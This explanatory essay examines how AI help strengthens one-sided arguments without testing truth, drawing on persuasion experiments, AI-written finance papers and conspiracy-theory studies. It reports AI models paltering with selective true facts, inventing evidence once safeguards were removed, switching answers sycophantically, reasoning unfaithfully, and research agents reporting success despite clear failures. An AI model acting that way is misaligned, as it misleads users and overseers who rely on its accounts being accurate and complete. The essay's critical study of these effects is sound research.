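# AI help that strengthens a case without testing whether it is true

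## Arguing for a conclusion and finding out whether it is true

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude will write an argument for almost any position a user names. A resident who dislikes the holiday flats on her street might type "write the strongest case that our town should ban short-term rentals" and have a letter for the town council within a minute. She could instead have asked, "should our town ban short-term rentals?"

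The letter will probably open with rents, because most councillors already worry about housing, and go on to late-night noise and streets that are half empty in winter. It will include only objections that are easy to answer. It will leave out the retired couple who pay their property tax by letting a spare room, the cafés that depend on weekend visitors, the cost of enforcing a ban, and milder measures such as a cap on permits. An answer to the open question would include most of these. Its conclusion might well be that the matter depends on how many homes the town has lost to visitors, a number that nobody in the conversation has looked up.

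Developers intend models to treat a request for an argument differently from a question. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a good answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" covers public revenue and fairness on one side and lost investment and capital flight on the other. When a user asks for an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys, the approved answer praises low-rise streets and the life on them. The example of a bad answer is a refusal that brings up the harm to growing cities. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for that model in Anthropic's own apps, also treat a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make, but they require the answer to end with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes. OpenAI's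 *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends compliance on the grounds of users' autonomy, arguing that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

The ban is a *supplied conclusion*, one that the user settles on before asking the AI to argue for it. The letter is a *one-sided case*, which includes what supports the conclusion and leaves out what counts against it. AI help can improve such a case in two senses that people easily confuse. *Persuasion uplift* is how much the help increases the case's power to persuade an audience, whether or not its conclusion is true. *Epistemic uplift* is how much the help increases the accuracy of what the user or the audience believes. Researchers can measure both.

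Suppose the letter convinces three councillors that a ban will lower rents. They are now closer to the truth if a ban would in fact lower rents, and further from it if it would not. The letter is equally well written and the persuasion uplift is the same in both cases, so nobody can find out whether a ban would lower rents by measuring that uplift.

### Advocacy, flattery and invention

Writing the letter is easily confused with two worse habits of AI systems, sycophancy and fabrication. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, as when the resident asks whether her reasoning holds up and the assistant praises a muddled argument. An example of fabrication would be citing a study of falling rents that nobody carried out.

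An assistant can write the resident's letter without flattering her or inventing evidence. Every figure in it can be real, and if she asks what the evidence shows overall, the assistant can tell her that it is mixed. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates arguing a case, sycophancy and fabrication in much this way. It forbids sycophancy. The facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question, and a user who wants criticism should get a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". It also lets the assistant make up government statistics for a user who asks for them for a satirical article, on the ground that this is not a lie when the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The resident did not ask for invented figures, and she can reasonably expect the ones in her letter to be real.

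A reader can't tell from the text alone, though, whether the user asked for an omission. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in language models, lists one-sidedness among the errors in models' reasoning about subjective dilemmas. One-sided reasoning gives only the advantages of the chosen option, or only the drawbacks of the rejected one, as if there were no dilemma. A related error is to admit a cost and then dismiss it as minor. Either would pass for competent advocacy in the resident's letter, but both are errors when the model presents the result as its considered choice.

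Much depends on who asked for the omission and who reads the result. By default, OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission when the assistant deliberately withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding, but an explicit instruction can override that default. OpenAI also bars the assistant from using selective emphasis to pursue its own agenda. The resident asked for the omission and knows what kind of document she has. If the councillor, who didn't ask for it, takes the letter for a survey of the evidence, its true statements may leave him with a false picture. Misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements is called *paltering*.

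Models may not follow these rules in practice. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published specifications, reports significant gaps. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic despite the company's ban on sycophancy. A user who asks for advocacy may therefore get some flattery too.

### Wanting a conclusion, and seeing only what supports it

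*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Most later work starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses the beliefs and methods that seem most likely to produce it.

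Even so, people cannot believe whatever they like. According to Kunda, someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion tries to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion, combine some of them into new supporting beliefs, and accept the conclusion only if they can gather enough support. For example, a student who wants to think he will do well at university recalls more of his successes than his failures. This feels objective to him, and he does not notice that he is using only part of what he knows, or that he might have justified the opposite conclusion if he had wanted to.

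Kunda admitted that the evidence for this biased search was mostly indirect and the case for it "by no means ironclad". Some of the more telling evidence concerns what weakens the bias. She describes an experiment in which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people for reasons supporting their answers to general-knowledge questions. This did not change people's confidence, which suggests that they had already gone over those reasons unprompted. Asking for reasons against their answers made them less confident. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that people still judged unwelcome research more harshly when told to be objective, but not when asked how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way.

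In Kunda's account, people can believe what they want to only as far as they can find reasons for it. She had in mind reasons that people mostly think of themselves. A resident who could think of two arguments for a ban can now ask an AI for ten, with references. This probably loosens the limit, but that is an extrapolation from Kunda's theory and needs its own test.

In any case, the wish for a particular conclusion is the resident's. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the materials from four earlier political experiments and found no strong match between the models' responses and those of the human participants. The models were mostly small, and a model can be biased in ways that people are not. Still, an instruction is enough to make an assistant write a slanted letter, and the result gives no reason to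 think it also needs a motive of its own.

The councillor sees only the three favourable studies in the letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have studied twelve towns with bans. Each study has a 70% chance of finding a fall in rents if bans lower them, and a 30% chance, through noise, if they do not. If someone had drawn the three studies at random, three findings of a fall would be (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7, times as probable if bans work as if they do not. This number is the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence. A councillor who started at even odds should then be about 93% sure that bans work.

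But the letter's author went through all twelve studies and picked three that found a fall, so the councillor has learned only that at least three of the twelve found one. That is almost certain if bans work, and it has about a 75% chance of happening if they do not. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.3, and he should be only 57% sure that bans work. If the author had thirty studies to choose from, three favourable ones would be almost no evidence.

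The right discount therefore depends on how much material there was and how thoroughly somebody searched it, and the reader of a letter rarely knows either. It also grows as search gets better, which is awkward for anyone hoping that a more capable assistant will make a one-sided letter more informative. (The same arithmetic can work against the advocate. If a thorough search for support turns up one feeble study, that is evidence against the ban.)

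People discount a language model's arguments more when they are warned that it may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model instructed to shift their views, on housing policy in one experiment and on a range of political questions in the other. Some participants first read a short warning that a user or company can prompt such models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about half, from a baseline of roughly eight points on a hundred-point scale. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect.

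The second experiment alone gave a borderline result, but the pooled estimate is fairly tight, between 37% and 60%. It implies that people discount less when they are not warned. It does not show whether half is the right discount, because the topics were contested political questions with no known answer, and readers who discount too steeply also end up with inaccurate beliefs.

### What one-sided argument needs in order to work

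The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber defend one-sided argument in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments in conversation, and only secondarily for improving a person's private conclusions. On this view, someone who wants to convince others should look for support. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence for what one already thinks, is therefore a normal part of making a case, but it does harm when nobody argues back.

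Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. People tend to pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people get this right alone, but in the cited experiments, groups who talked it over reached 80%. The transcripts show most participants changing their minds only after the others had thoroughly convinced them, so the groups were not simply deferring to their cleverest member.

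Wanting a claim to be false can even help people test it. In a version of the task where the rule attached a negative stereotype to the participants' own group, so that they wanted it to be false, more than half found the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% in the other conditions.

Mercier and Sperber conclude that a group solves problems efficiently when each member collects arguments for one solution and the others test them, because nobody then has to examine every option. I would be cautious about generalizing from the puzzles, since one person can demonstrate the answer to another, which isn't possible with a housing policy. Mercier and Sperber describe the results of group work on other kinds of task as very mixed. The practical advice does not depend on the evolutionary part of the theory, which is contested. Mercier and Sperber (2019) still only hoped that some version of it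 would become dominant.

The advice does depend on there being an opponent of similar strength. Mercier and Sperber report that the direction and strength of the arguments available to a group's members predict where the group ends up. If the supporters of a ban have an assistant and a week to prepare while the café owners have only a free evening, the discussion may drift towards the ban for reasons unrelated to rents.

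There also has to be a judge who hears both sides and would rather be right than win, and the advocate should not be that judge. The division of labour works best when bias affects how people make arguments but not how they weigh them, which is hard for people with a stake in the outcome. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with almost identical methods and opposite findings. Both camps rated the study they disliked as much worse conducted, arguing for their side when their task was to evaluate the evidence. Courts are designed to meet these conditions, at least in principle, with opposing lawyers and a separate judge or jury.

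A private chat with an assistant often meets none of these conditions. Nobody in it speaks for the café owners, and the only person judging the letter is the resident, who chose its conclusion before reading it. The closing counterarguments that Anthropic asks for partly fill the role of an opponent, but a few lines are unlikely to match the strength of the letter, and she can delete them before she sends it. This doesn't matter much if she had already weighed the question and wants help speaking at a public hearing, where others will reply and the council will decide, but it matters a good deal if she is still making up her mind and takes the strength of the letter as a sign that she was right.

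The cases that follow differ mainly in which of these conditions hold. Finance papers written to explain results already found are an example of large-scale advocacy in research. Experiments with conspiracy theories, with users who hear their own side argued, and with a rule-guessing game track what individuals come to believe or discover. Lawsuits by people without lawyers and a US government plan to draft rules with AI involve institutions that have their own judges or procedures. Debates between AI systems and displays of both sides are attempts to restore the missing opponent.

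## Hundreds of finance papers written to explain results already found

In research, the supplied conclusion is often a pattern someone has noticed in data. They then need a reason for it, because reviewers and editors tend to want one. Robert Novy-Marx of the University of Rochester and Mihail Velikov of Penn State, who both study stock markets, had a language model come up with such reasons and write hundreds of papers. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026) presents the result partly as a demonstration of efficiency and partly as a warning.

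The papers are about return predictors, figures from companies' accounts that help forecast which shares will do better than others. Finance journals have documented more than 200. In late 2023, while he and Novy-Marx were searching for new ones, Velikov thought that language models "might be really good at coming up with stories" to explain them, he recalls in Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

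### From 30,000 candidates to 380 papers

Novy-Marx and Velikov describe the search in an earlier working paper, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025). They began with 31,460 candidates, each either a ratio of two items in a company's accounts or the yearly change in one item divided by another. They removed duplicates and candidates with too few companies or less than thirty years of data, which left 17,074. For each of these, they sorted companies into ten groups by its value and compared the later returns of shares in the top and bottom groups. For 7,102 candidates the gap was statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.

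They then made the test harder. Sorting into five broader groups left 1,249 candidates. That number fell to 640 when they changed the cut-offs and gave large companies more weight, so that a result could not rest on very small ones. Only 183 still predicted returns after the researchers allowed for six patterns already known to finance researchers. A last comparison with the most similar published predictors left 96, or 95 in the published study.

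Software turned the results for each predictor into a report with all the tables of a finance paper but no explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 then named each predictor and wrote four complete papers about it, each with a different theory and citations to support it. The 380 papers took about 12 hours, according to Penn State.

Novy-Marx and Velikov list the four approaches on the project's web page. One version attributes the pattern to slow diffusion of information, where investors are late to notice something in the accounts and prices catch up afterwards. A consumption-based version treats the higher return as compensation for risk, because the shares lose value just when households are cutting back. A production-based version starts from companies' investment decisions, and the fourth leaves the choice of theory open.

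The 2025 prompt for the introductions called for economic mechanisms linking the predictor to returns, with a citation for each claim, followed by the results, strongest first. It also ruled out speculation beyond the data. A separate prompt for the conclusion requested limitations. Neither prompt called for a check on whether the mechanism was the right one.

Even the predictors' names could mislead readers. In the 2025 list, 37 of the predictors are the yearly change in a company's common stock, each divided by a different item, and another 22 are the same calculation for newly issued long-term debt. Many of these probably capture much the same thing. GPT-3.5, which named the predictors in that version, called the change in stock divided by receivables "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", although the calculation involves neither inventory nor cash flow. It called the change in stock divided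 by selling and administrative costs the "Revenue Efficiency Factor". A reader who came across the papers one at a time could easily take these predictors for separate discoveries.

Penn State describes the papers as nearly indistinguishable from human work. In 2025 the evidence for their quality was Novy-Marx and Velikov's own reading. They found the economic mechanisms plausible and the descriptions of the data accurate, but they were still planning to check whether each theory matched its results, for example whether an effect the theory predicted would be larger among small companies was in fact larger. They also found invented references. Citations to well-known papers in leading journals were mostly right, and the invented ones tended to appear where the text needed a more specific or recent source.

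Invented references are turning up in published research too. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University that covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one work that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Fortune (2026) notes that not all of these references came from AI, though Topaz thinks AI now has a lot to do with them. Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but that check won't catch a real paper cited in support of the wrong theory.

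### What the tests covered

The statistical tests give some reason to believe that, over at least thirty years, companies with a high value of the predictor earned different returns from companies with a low value. No test in the search gives evidence about why the returns differed. Novy-Marx and Velikov are clear about this. They claim that the findings are reliable, but make no such claim for the interpretation.

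Each of the 95 predictors has one paper arguing that its extra return exists because investors are slow to notice something, and another arguing that the return is payment for risk. If the return comes from investors' mistakes, it should shrink as more people learn of it. If it is payment for risk, it should last. A pattern can have more than one cause, but where one of these is the main cause, the paper arguing for the other is wrong, and if the pattern was luck, both papers are wrong. Because the same process produced both papers, how polished they are doesn't show which is right.

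In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term *HARKing*, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, for forming a hypothesis to fit a result and then presenting it as if it had come first. (The 2025 version lists the author of every generated paper as "I. M. Harking".) Unlike a real prediction, an explanation written to fit a known result had no chance of failing to match it, so the match is no evidence for the explanation.

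Novy-Marx and Velikov don't think explaining a result afterwards is always bad science. They point to the legend of Newton, who saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. But Newton's theory also covered the planets and the tides, so other people had many more chances to find it wrong than if it had explained only the apple.

### What a good explanation is worth when every claim has one

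How much a good explanation should raise a reader's confidence in a claim depends on how often false claims have equally good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 claims are true, and that researchers can write a good explanation for 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Then 180 true claims and 70 false ones will have good explanations. A reader who sees a good explanation should therefore raise the estimated probability that the claim is true from 30% to 72% (180 of 250).

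Now let an AI write good rationales for 98% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones. This time 294 true claims and 665 false ones have a good rationale. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, and the reader's estimate should rise only from 30% to about 31%. The writing may be better than before, but it no longer separates true claims from false ones. (Evidence that a chatbot generates from the user's own hypothesis can lose its value in a similar way, as a later case about a rule-guessing game shows.)

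A missing rationale also used to be informative. In the first case, a busy reader could reasonably set aside the 750 claims without one, since only 16% of them are true. In the second case, only 41 claims lack a rationale.

Readers who notice the change lose a useful clue, but those who don't are worse off, because they will be 72% sure of claims when only 31% of them are true. For these readers, the persuasion uplift is large and the epistemic uplift is negative.

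AI help could instead make a good rationale stronger evidence. If it raised the share of true claims with a good rationale to 98% and left the share for false claims at 10%, the likelihood ratio would rise to nearly 10. In experiments from a study listed in New Economics Papers (2026), employers and startup investors judged candidates 4–9% less accurately when the candidates had access to ChatGPT. But access made judgements of candidates from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, perhaps because clumsy English had been hiding their ability.

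Employers on Freelancer.com, a site for short-term jobs, used to treat a cover letter tailored to the job as a sign of a good worker. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing letters. Employers relied more on work histories instead. They adjusted immediately, and experienced employers adjusted more.

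Able applicants can still lose out when readers adjust. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), which uses data from the same site, simulates a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. In that simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Researchers with a sound theory may face the same problem if good writing no longer sets it apart.

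### Slanted reasoning that nobody requested

Novy-Marx and Velikov told the model which result to explain, but a much weaker nudge is sometimes enough. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* put about 6,000 questions to six models, with and without a remark that the user or a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Roughly half the questions had a correct answer, and the rest were moral dilemmas or matters of opinion.

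Reasoning step by step usually made the models less likely to switch to the professor's suggested answer. On questions that Qwen-2.5 had answered correctly without a hint, it switched 84% of the time when it answered directly and 21% of the time when it reasoned first. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 16% to 25% with reasoning.

When the models did give in on a question of opinion, their reasoning was mostly one-sided. In one example, a novelist feels guilty about enjoying the torture scenes he is writing, and the user leans towards his giving them up. Qwen-2.5 lists five considerations, from the novelist's mental health to the effect on readers, and none ends up favouring the scenes. It grants that the scenes are crucial to the story, but in the same sentence turns to what his enjoyment might reveal about his emotional detachment.

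On questions with a correct answer, the most common fault was a conclusion that contradicted the argument before it, which a careful reader can spot. An argument that leaves out the trade-offs stays coherent, so it contains no contradiction to find. Length, vocabulary and sentence structure are little help either, because they hardly differed between reasoning with a hint and reasoning without one.

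The labels for one-sidedness come from only three small open models, and all six models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to how often current systems do this. But frontier models can also fit reasons to answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports related behaviour in tests of 15 of them, in response to the form of a question. In some cases a model altered its facts for one version of a question but not for another, in a way that supported the answer it was already biased towards.

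A researcher who mentions a favourite theory while asking what explains a pattern may therefore get something close to one of the 380 papers, even without asking for a case for that theory.

### Whether human explanations were any better

Researchers were explaining results after the fact long before they had language models, and in this part of finance it is not clear that their explanations were worth much. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann, 2022) compared predictors from peer-reviewed papers with predictors found by data mining alone. According to Novy-Marx and Velikov, both kinds kept only about half of their predictive power outside the original data. If a published theory made so little difference, its likelihood ratio as evidence that a pattern would last was already close to 1, and AI could do little to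 weaken that evidence further. The figures of 60% and 10% would then be far too generous to human theorists in this field, though they may suit fields where theories are harder to adjust to fit a result.

Looking at the data before theorizing can even be the better way to find a good idea. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) begins with a simple model. Each idea has a true quality, μ, but researchers see only a measured quality, μ + ε, where ε is random error. A theory rules out some of the ideas. A researcher who theorizes in advance picks at random from those that remain, while a researcher who theorizes afterwards picks the idea with the highest measured quality.

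If measurements are at all informative, picking the idea with the highest score will usually yield a better idea than picking at random. The score will also exaggerate how good that idea is, because the top-scoring idea tends to have had a lucky error. If quality and error both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, the top idea's true quality will on average be half of its measured quality. That is about the share of predictive power that survived in finance, although the figure of one half depends on assuming equal spreads.

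In this model, a theory can contribute only by ruling ideas out. If an AI can write a respectable theory for every idea, theory rules out nothing, and picking the best result that is consistent with theory is the same as picking the best result overall. People with flexible imaginations could always do this to some extent, but a human theorist would struggle to write four rival theories for each of 95 patterns in half a day, and referees would have trouble reading them all.

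The theories didn't change the statistics, so a reader who only wants to know whether a pattern held in the past could skip the explanation and look at the tables. But that reader should remember how many candidates there were. A single test at the 5% level would pass about 850 of 17,074 worthless candidates. The 7,102 that passed the first test are far more than luck would produce, and the 95 survivors passed several tests, some of them much harder. Still, we can't tell from those counts how many of the 95 were lucky.

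The tables themselves are harder to trust when an AI also runs the analysis. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, found that models consistently reported success despite clear failures. One cause was that they judged an experiment by report files from an earlier stage without checking the raw logs. Newer models may do better. AI also makes it easier for others to rerun an analysis, as Novy-Marx and Velikov point out, if the original researchers share their data and code.

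### Evidence that stays costly to fake

Better prose has no effect on some kinds of evidence. In a *preregistered* study, researchers file their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, which keeps them from fitting the hypothesis to the result. In an *out-of-sample* test, they test a pattern on data that wasn't used to find it. The 2025 search used data up to December 2023, so researchers can test every predictor in it on share prices since then.

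Testing the pattern out of sample doesn't test the theory unless the theory predicts something beyond the pattern. Novy-Marx and Velikov want the profession to judge economic stories partly by the new predictions they make. One such prediction is whether the extra return will fade or last. Suppose a prediction like this comes true 80% of the time if the theory is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If it comes true, the likelihood ratio is 4, whoever wrote the theory, and a reader's confidence in the theory should rise from 31% to about 64%.

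Theories that are easy to produce can weaken even this kind of evidence, because more of them get tested. Of 300 wrong theories, about 60 would pass that test by luck, and a reader who sees only those 60 will be badly misled. Preregistration has the same weakness. Someone can file fifty hypotheses and publish only the one that worked, or file a hypothesis after secretly looking at the data. A registry therefore helps most when readers can also see the failures and when the data do not exist at the time of filing. For research that uses a language model as its measuring instrument, the title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests meeting the second condition by fixing the analysis now and running it on a model that nobody has been able to try.

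## One model arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

Each of Novy-Marx and Velikov's 95 predictors came with papers defending rival theories, but nobody measured what readers of those papers ended up believing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured changes in belief about conspiracy theories in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for a theory with some people and against it with others, and recorded how much each group's beliefs changed.

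One-sided advocacy by AI would be less of a worry if models were much better at arguing for true claims than for false ones, because a model that argued whatever it was told to would still push people towards the truth on balance. We have some reason to hope for this, since true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. But an advocate who doesn't care about the truth has more material to choose from.

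### How the experiments worked

Costello and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for belief and for doubt. After a language model screened the answers for genuine uncertainty, the researchers analysed only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, so excluding them let the researchers assign the model's side at random and compare similar people.

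Participants knew they would be chatting with an AI assistant. They could send it up to ten messages, and afterwards they rated the theory again.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The second used the standard model with almost the same instructions. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The table gives the average change in belief, and the average accuracy of the model's factual claims on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

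| Model | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

### About equally persuasive in both directions

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the small differences were well within what chance could produce. OpenAI's safeguards also made no detectable difference. The standard model argued for a conspiracy as readily as the retrained one.

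One participant in the first experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model told this person about classified documents and about laboratories finding barium and aluminium in the air. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and in their last messages they called for people to stand up to those in power. This case was extreme, as the average rise was about 20 points among people who discussed COVID-19 theories and about 14 among those who discussed the assassination of President Kennedy.

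In the first experiment, arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments in favour to change beliefs by a large amount, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. Arguments against moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 8% for arguments in favour. Small shifts were more common with arguments in favour. The promoting model seems to have persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking model got a smaller number to give it up almost completely. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, and they treat it as a lead for further research.

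Every participant heard one side or the other, so there was no comparison group that had a neutral conversation. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gap between the two groups, about 25 points in each of the first two experiments, than for how much belief rose in one group and fell in the other. This matters most for the rise of 4.8 points, the smallest figure in the table, because even a slight change from thinking about the theory for a while would be a large part of it.

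People also preferred the model that promoted the conspiracy. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because they had picked theories they half believed and the debunking model had to contradict them. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but rose more among those who heard the case for the conspiracy. The two groups rated their models as about equally unbiased. Training a model on ratings like these would nudge it towards promoting conspiracy theories.

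### Undoing the damage

After the second rating, the experimenters told everyone in the promoting group that the AI might have misled them. Another AI chat then rebutted the false claims from the first chat. Belief fell from the second rating by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. In both experiments, it ended up below where it had started.

This is encouraging, but the conditions for the correction were nearly ideal. It came within minutes, from a model that had the whole transcript, and after the experimenters had admitted the deception. Someone who picks up a theory from a chatbot at home will rarely have any of these advantages. Participants also gave their last rating right after the correction, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

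### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the model had instructions to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence", even when arguing for something that never happened. Perplexity's Sonar, an AI system that can search the web, scored each of the model's factual claims, nearly 96,000 across the three experiments, or about 40 per conversation. The instruction worked in that claims in favour of conspiracies scored 90, almost the same as claims against them, but belief in the conspiracies still rose.

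Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the selective use of true statements described earlier. The following example is not from the transcripts, but it concerns the Kennedy assassination, which 178 people discussed in the first experiment. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy's death was probably the result of a conspiracy. The CIA had hidden its plots to kill Fidel Castro from the original inquiry. Two days after the assassination, a nightclub owner shot the main suspect on live television. A persuader could present these true statements and leave out that the committee relied heavily on an analysis of a police sound recording, and that a panel of the National Academy of Sciences rejected that analysis in 1982.

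A fact-checker that scores claims one at a time would give this argument a perfect score, because it scores only the claims the argument includes. The similar scores of 90 and 91 therefore don't mean that the two sides were equally informative. Costello and colleagues point out that automated monitors that look for deception by AI systems could have the same limitation.

Lies may not have contributed much to the increase in belief, even when the model was free to tell them. In the first experiment, the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief by 13.4 points, close to the average for all promoting conversations. The figures for the second and third experiments were 9.7 and 8.2 points. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves because accuracy was not randomly assigned within each experiment. A theory with a lot of true detail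 around it is probably easier to argue for accurately and also easier to believe.

The Kennedy example also shows a weakness in the design. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for claims with little support, though they accept that some are true. Participants chose their own theories, and the screening let in loosely related ideas such as sightings of mythical animals. Anyone who chose a true theory moved closer to the truth when the model promoted it. Many of the theories have no *ground truth*, a known correct answer to score beliefs against, so any estimate of epistemic uplift from these numbers has to assume that the theories are false.

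### When the model ended up on the other side

The average rise in belief of 4.8 points in the third experiment combines two kinds of conversation. In about 15% of the chats where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so. A review of 60 of these chats found that the model often began by arguing for the theory, then drifted into arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief in these chats fell by 14.4 points, more than the average for deliberate debunking.

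The effect of the remaining chats follows from simple arithmetic. If belief rose by *x* in 85.4% of chats and fell by 14.4 in the other 14.6%, then

0.854*x* − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8

and *x* is about 8. So where the model did argue for the conspiracy, using only claims it took to be accurate, it kept roughly two thirds of the standard model's effect of 11.9. (The paper calls this a 67% reduction, but its other figures fit only if 67% is the share that remained.) A separate comparison, limited to theories that the model was willing to argue both ways, put promotion 3.2 points behind debunking. That agrees with a figure of about 8, although the margin of error runs from almost nothing to 6 points.

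The instruction lowered the average by seven points. A little under half of that drop came from the model arguing against the conspiracy instead of for it, and the rest came from the model making a weaker case for it. The first effect may not be dependable, because a newer model that follows instructions more closely might argue for the conspiracy every time, and one with stricter honesty training might refuse more often.

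Costello and colleagues present such an instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse, and anyone setting out to spread a conspiracy theory could leave it out. It would protect people only if developers built it in where their customers couldn't remove it. Even then, carefully selected true claims could move a user's belief by eight points, and the user would have no false statement to object to.

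### Persuading with a large number of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK, across 707 political issues. A model argued for a set position on one issue, and the researchers then compared people's opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

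The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points on a hundred-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than the basic instruction to persuade. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

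Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. In these conversations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

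Hackenburg and colleagues do not conclude that the false claims made these models more persuasive, because the pattern would look the same if inaccuracy were only a by-product of making more claims. The most persuasive setup made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, roughly 15 accurate and 7 inaccurate. The average setup made 5.6, roughly 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate. A model that has to produce 22 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. The most persuasive setup also made about three times as many accurate claims as the average one, which could explain its extra persuasiveness.

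Two further results favour the by-product explanation. When the researchers told a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. And after they controlled for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so that test could have missed a modest benefit from lying.

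This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where ordering the model to be accurate weakened its case for the theories but did not measurably weaken its case against them. The subject matter may explain the difference. On tax or housing, both sides have plenty of true facts to use, so inventing more adds little. An advocate for a theory with hardly any true evidence relies more on invented claims, so an order to be accurate weakens the case more.

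Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how long the effect lasted, which Costello and colleagues did not report for newly acquired conspiracy beliefs. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in political opinion remained. A 200-word message from the same model had a smaller immediate effect than a conversation, but still shifted opinion by about seven points. The message result is probably a better guide to how the resident's letter on short-term rentals could affect a councillor than any result from a ten-message chat.

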